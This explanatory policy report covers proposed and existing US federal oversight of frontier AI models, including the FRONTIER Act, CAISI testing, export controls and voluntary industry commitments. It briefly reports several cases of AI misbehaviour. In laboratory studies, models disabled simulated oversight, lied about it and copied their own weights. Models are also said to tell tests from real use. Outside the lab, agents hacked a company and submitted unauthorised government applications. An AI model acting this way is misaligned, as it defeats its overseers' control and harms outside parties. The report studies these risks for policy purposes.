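# Federal Oversight of Frontier AI Models in the United States: What a Government-Set Standard Would Need to Cover

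## What is a frontier AI model, and what harm would a federal standard guard against?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Most of the companies that train such models are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are the best known), and Congress has never passed a statute on how they must handle severe risks. Oversight so far consists of executive orders, voluntary promises, a few state laws and improvised uses of older federal powers. During 2026 members of Congress began drafting a federal standard, meaning national rules for these companies. The main example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for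 advanced AI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest federal proposal yet. It is not yet law. On 17 September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The question became urgent within a few months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model of the same class, from public use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents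 hacked another company, Hugging Face, over the summer, and that in September the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace of development.

### From foundation model to frontier model

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are foundation models, but a program that only reads chest X-rays is not.

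The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, explains how developers make these models. Developers build a network of connected nodes in many layers and feed it billions or trillions of examples. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong, so nobody writes out the rules the model follows. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

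Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bill sets the line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and counts later fine-tuning along with the original run. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, while 100,000 such chips would need just under twelve days. Training compute appeals to lawmakers largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. But it is only a rough guide to those abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and the bill does not count computation during use. Lawmakers and experts dispute where the line belongs.

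The model weights are the strengths of the connections. The developer's spending on training produces these weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It loses that control once it publishes the weights or someone steals them, because nobody can recall the copies and the safeguards become easier to remove.

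GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that gives users access to several models through a chat window, with filters and web access. An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human supervision. Developers create one by giving a model tools, such as a browser and the ability to run code, and setting it a goal that takes many steps.

### The dangers that recur in the bills

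The bills in Congress differ widely in method, but they address the same few risks, which are that a model will help someone build a weapon, do serious harm with no human watching, or escape its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act covers all three, while other proposals cover only some. Among those WLRN lists, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working means of shutting down their systems, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, would have a federal standards body write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents.

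**Help with weapons.** The bill names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. On biology, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. The effect on real attacks is much less clear. The best evidence comes from "uplift" studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. One recent study found that models helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but their samples were small and the models they tested are now old. Laws and treaties also limit what researchers may test, so they often use harmless substitute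 procedures. A would-be attacker also still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult work by hand.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, because criminals and state-linked groups already use these systems. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the same report, which predates Mythos, AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger up to the end of 2025, and it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

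**Harmful acts without human oversight.** This category in the bill covers a cyberattack by a model, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The drafters use these crimes only to describe the conduct, because the crimes generally depend on intent and courts have no settled way to find intent in a model. This was the most speculative-sounding part of the subject until the recent Hugging Face hack, which was a real case.

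**Escape from control.** Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that a system would need the ability to undermine its overseers, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. Researchers have seen parts of this behavior in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal at all costs have switched off simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did, and in at least one study a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. The bill's wording is looser, covering a model "evading control" of its developer or user without requiring that the escape be permanent.

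### How the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk

The term "catastrophic risk" carries most of the weight in the FRONTIER Act. It fixes what a developer's safety framework has to address and what outside assessors examine, and an imminent risk of this kind is the ground on which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. To qualify, a risk has to pass several tests at once:

- It is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
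- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives weapons help that is not publicly available, commits one of the unsupervised acts described above, or evades control.

The definition covers risk, so no harm needs to have occurred yet. It excludes three things: information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Loss of equity value does not count as harm to property.

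Hypothetical cases show what the definition covers on a plain reading. It includes a model that guides a group through an unpublished step in making a nerve agent, with a mass-casualty attack as the foreseeable result, but not a model that only repeats a textbook. A developer could not argue that a rival's model gives the same answer, because the public source has to be something other than a foundation model. Thousands of unrelated frauds that together cost $2 billion would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident reaches the threshold. A stock-market crash that erased far more than that in share value would probably be excluded too. A lawful military operation that relied on a frontier model would be excluded regardless of how many people it killed.

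The exclusion for public information looks the hardest to apply. Much of the help that worries biosecurity experts consists of published material that a model has gathered, explained and tailored to one person's failed experiment. Bengio and colleagues add that models can supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. The bill leaves regulators and courts to decide whether scattered journal articles are "substantially similar" to this kind of tailored guidance, and their answer will determine how much of the biological risk the definition covers.

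The definition excludes many harms, such as discrimination by an automated hiring tool or a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. It also excludes job loss. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general-purpose AI, and several studies that find falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, though studies of overall employment in the United States and Denmark found no effect. These excluded harms are spread over many people and separate events, and some are better documented than anything on the bill's list. The sponsors chose to prioritize severity over frequency, which is easier to defend because the bill leaves other laws in place, including state laws that protect minors.

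### Rules on development and rules on use

American debates about AI law center on the distinction between making a model and using one. Rules on development apply to the company that trains the model and might require it to test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and publish a safety framework, while rules on use apply to whoever puts the model to work, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital that sorts patients. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June and later split into separate bills, defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment. Bullock quotes the definition as including setting the training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

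Rules on use alone cannot replace a frontier standard, because some risks arise before release. A thief can steal a model's weights before it has any customers, and a developer may run a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it. Discrimination, by contrast, often depends on how a particular employer or lender applies the tool. The FRONTIER Act follows this division. It would take over catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting by developers from the states, but leave them free to regulate deployers and users through civil rights, privacy and consumer law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the state laws the bill would displace as closely related frontier-safety statutes, such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

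Some laws blur this line. Bullock points to child-safety laws for chatbots, including Idaho's, that formally apply to "operators" but that a company could realistically satisfy only by changing how it trains the model.

### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

The federal government has several instruments for setting such rules, and they differ in force. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can impose duties on private companies and penalties for breaking them, and it can stay in force until Congress repeals it. An agency rule fills in the details. Congress delegates the power to write the rule, the agency publishes a draft and takes public comments, and the final version has the force of law. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks in this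 way. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones, and the next president can cancel it. A voluntary agreement is a company's promise, and a company that breaks it usually risks only its reputation. These instruments can overlap. For example, a 2026 executive order that Bullock describes called for the National Security Agency to lead a voluntary testing programme for developers.

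### How likely are these harms?

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some researchers consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and how much access people will give them, and present-day evidence settles little of this. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

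Two things weaken that reassurance. First, the report considered evidence published before December 2025, so it predates both Mythos and the Hugging Face hack. The hack does not meet the report's demanding definition of lost control, but it happened outside a laboratory and harmed a company. Second, the report found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a good test result is now weaker evidence that a model is safe.

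President Donald Trump is the most prominent sceptic. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Trump's question is a reason to wonder about the executives' motives, but it has no bearing on what the models can do. Sceptical experts have a better argument, which is that capable systems may never resist control, or that people will notice if they do.

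A federal standard does not depend on who wins that argument, because the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars is far short of extinction. A cyberattack on a hospital network or a payment system could plausibly reach it without any model escaping human control. The Trump administration has already acted on that kind of risk. It restricted Fable 5 in June, a decision Bullock attributes to concern about cyber capabilities.

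## What can the federal government do today without a new law?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on their training runs, their safety tests and their protection of the model weights. His authority to bind private companies came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), survived under another name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). A president could try the 2023 approach again, so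 long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

### CAISI and its testing agreements

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every dangerous request. Experts from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

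LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 29 September renaming AI "super intelligence". CAISI's official name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains more familiar.

NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out the centre's mandate. The centre runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The office that examines companies' models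 therefore also argues against foreign rules on those companies. That need not distort test results, but the combination is awkward for anyone who hopes the centre will become a regulator.

The bigger limit is that CAISI has no power to demand a model or delay a release, and the public sees little of what it finds. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's June executive order. NIST's site does list a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Without published results for American models, outsiders cannot tell whether those 40 evaluations led any developer to change anything.

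### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up another route for testing models before release and gave the security agencies the central role. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a very similar text because he feared it would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference between the two versions, a cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days and that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations.

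The process runs as follows:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret way of measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. A model that reaches a set threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can work with the government to find out whether a model still in development will qualify.
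3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together. The idea is that a bank or a power company gets the model early enough to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

The NSA director has the final say on which models are covered, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that because the benchmark is secret, the government can widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

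A "covered frontier model" therefore differs from a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, which uses training compute as its test. Measuring capability directly is arguably better, but the June order measures only one kind of capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements could still cover that model, but only if the developer chose to share it.

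The order's binding instructions apply to federal agencies. CISA must issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian government systems. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must set up a clearinghouse through which companies and infrastructure operators can share newly found software flaws and distribute fixes. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

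Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The final text includes a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The order could not have created a licensing system anyway, and the clause does not affect the licensing powers agencies hold under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

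Several lawyers doubt that "voluntary" describes the arrangement well. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutional structure it creates. Mondaq's article argues that taking part may become nearly compulsory, because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Some evidence for this appeared within a month. On 26 June, at the government's request, a developer other than Anthropic released its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government.

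### The secret testing framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to companies in the process (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

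The government has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark itself. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. It is much less clear why the government must also hide the procedure, including who may apply, what the government promises to protect, and what happens when a model does alarmingly well.

The secrecy could also defeat the framework's purpose. Industry figures quoted in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* worried that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping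 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported a related complaint that the government may be quietly choosing which companies get a head start.

On 10 September the framework was still unpublished. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has written to the White House to ask for publication. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Any list of participants therefore depends on companies that choose to speak. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive".

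### The Fable 5 export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including foreign citizens who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it had no technical means of blocking only foreigners at such short notice. It disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans.

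The government did not publish the letter or explain it at the time. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With this method, anyone could use the models' full cyber abilities, including finding zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and writing working code to exploit them.

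Anthropic replied that the weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If that is right, the order singled out one company for an industry-wide problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an analysis in an online law journal, notes that this led to speculation about motive, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. That speculation is unconfirmed. The government has a plausible security reason for the order, but the public record lacks the technical evidence needed to judge between the two accounts.

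Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5, the model on general sale. Commerce withdrew the original order on 30 June, eighteen days after Lutnick signed it.

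### Does export law reach access to a model?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, even if no published rule requires one. Just Security describes the practice as fairly routine for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. These letters usually cover particular counterparties, and a public rule often follows. This letter was the first to cover every foreign national.

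Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order. The first was section 4817 of the Act, which allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section provides for several departments to identify those technologies together, but the official position was that this order required no interagency review. The second was a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds the legal reasoning much less secure. Its doubts concern what the department was controlling, what counts as an export, and how far the order could extend.

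Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Chip designs easily fit this definition. The letter did not identify the items for which Fable 5 was supposedly necessary. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the most ambitious earlier attempt at AI export controls, covered model weights but not the model as such. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule.

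The argument over remote access matters most for future policy. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it. Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading that is more favorable to the government, in which the department was concerned with the offensive material the models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. On that reading, a chatbot that drafts letters for customers in Toronto would not be affected, though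 the law does not define the boundary.

The government's case is weakest on geographic scope. The military-intelligence regulation applies to listed countries, such as China and Russia, but Commerce cited it to support a licence requirement for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Now that Commerce has withdrawn the order, a judge could well find nothing left to decide. The department would then keep a power that no court has confirmed or denied, and every developer with foreign customers would have to plan for its possible use.

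Even if the power is lawful, it is badly suited to frontier oversight. It applies only when a foreign person gets access, so it does not cover a model that only American staff use inside the company. It creates no duty to test a model, protect its weights from a domestic thief or report an accident. The government can use it to stop a product overnight, and did so here without publishing a reason or a standard for the company to meet. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could improve on this without Congress by publishing a control under 0Y521, a holding category in export law for newly identified items. Developers would then at least know which technical characteristics worry the government.

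### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, is investigating frontier developers under existing law. Its founding statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions.

Deception is easier to apply to AI safety than unfairness. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can treat the statement like any other false claim about a product. A developer that promises nothing faces much less legal risk, which gives companies a reason to say less. To prove unfairness, the agency has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. That test suits harm that has already reached customers better than it suits a model that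 might later help someone attack a city, or one that breaks into another company's network during a training run.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the other two leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to LBC, the task force's job is to review the risks of AI and the existing channels for reporting breaches and hacks, and to recommend how the government could respond better under the authority it already has.

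The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The White House said they did not discuss new laws or rules.

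The Force has taken its firmest line on incident reporting. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, and Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In their first case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton raised the incident on television on 17 October to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites.

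A presidential task force cannot make reporting mandatory without a new law or an agency that can rely on an existing statute, as Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Without either, Clayton can ask companies to report and pressure those that refuse. That pressure may work on the big developers, which have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the intelligence chief and the head of the FTC. It would probably work less well on a small or foreign-owned company that does little business with the federal government.

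On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the practices, which include giving agents the least access they need, building ways to cut them off quickly, and assuming that they will often find and exploit any weakness in their surroundings.

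The guidance also defines a "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. The AI system is the source of the problem, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment could count even if it hacks nothing. The definition excludes an agent that follows hidden instructions from an attacker, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. They also define a "near-miss" as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. A mandatory reporting system would need roughly similar definitions, so the guidance may become more important than its voluntary status suggests.

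On 3 December, members of the Force met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises made in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

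## Are voluntary commitments enough, or must the duties be law?

The six companies met the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December to work on the details of the newest in a series of promises. Presidents of both parties have relied on such agreements since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how well companies keep them.

### The promises of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies agreed to "red-team" new models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments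 and each other, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish each model's capabilities and limits. The other three commitments covered marking AI-generated content, researching social risks, and working on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, but Congress has not yet passed any.

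The 2024 commitments, made at an international summit in Seoul that May, bear more directly on catastrophic risk. Companies promised to write policies explaining how they assess risks and at what threshold they will act to reduce them, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Several American bills would now make these policies, known as safety frameworks, compulsory. Each company writes its own policy, so it also chooses its own thresholds.

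On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both while the company trains a model and once the model is in use. They should also stop models from hacking or getting into systems they were not meant to reach.
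2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This arrangement establishes who checks whom but doesn't define what counts as safe enough. The law firm's summary mentions no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, no qualifications for the auditor, no duty to publish an audit and no penalty. The signatories had no standards when they signed, and agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". In December they accepted deadlines for auditors and minimum standards, which partly addresses these omissions, but the companies will apparently write much of what their auditors check them against.

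Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six. Crowell & Moring also points out that the Accord is presented as representing companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them. A great many companies deploy such models, compared with the very few that train them.

### Have companies kept their promises?

Wang and colleagues provide the most thorough answer for the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

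The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). None of the other ten scored above 53%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

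The study's main weakness is that it covers only what companies disclose. A company may score zero without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a developer has good reason not to describe the defences around its weights in detail. Some signatories also do little model development, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them.

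Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether a company would have done the same things without the commitments.

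The pattern is still informative despite these problems. Every company published what its models could do, which is also good advertising, but only Anthropic documented a programme for catching insider threats, which is expensive and wins few customers. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. Secrecy explains some of this, but the results are what one would expect if companies mostly keep the promises that suit them, and that makes voluntary rules least reliable where a duty is costly and hard for outsiders to see.

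The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements use precise wording and require companies to report publicly on what they did, perhaps after six months. The Accord's external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, but much of its value will depend on whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

A company can also keep a promise for years and then drop it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge, and no regulator had to approve the change. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

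Nine months later the company did slow down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said the delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no safety incident had prompted it. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. Voluntary restraint does happen, then, but it puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals carry on.

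### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary rules are quicker to adopt than laws. The signatories of the Accord went from a one-page text to deadlines for hiring auditors in about nine weeks, while Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Voluntary rules are also easier to change when they turn out to be badly designed. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments let policymakers see policy prototypes in action. Companies were writing safety frameworks, for example, well before legislators thought of requiring them.

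Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who is preparing a frontier bill, replies that a statute can be flexible too. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she describes her proposal as built to adapt as the technology changes. Congress can leave the details to agency rules, as the FRONTIER Act does. Rulemaking is slower than a meeting at the White House, but companies cannot opt out of the rules.

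The White House is the most powerful defender of the voluntary approach, though it does not oppose every federal statute. Its legislative framework of 20 March opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", so the law the administration wants would restrain states more than developers. Trump went further in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*).

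The administration's main reason is competition with China. Amodei, who wants binding rules, concedes part of the point. He writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a 90-day wait could shrink that lead by a quarter to a half. This is an upper limit because other work would continue during the wait, but it is still a serious loss.

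The argument is much weaker against duties that take little time, such as reporting incidents, and it supports a duty to secure model weights, because a developer that loses its weights to China also loses its lead. Weight security is where the 2023 signatories scored worst. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

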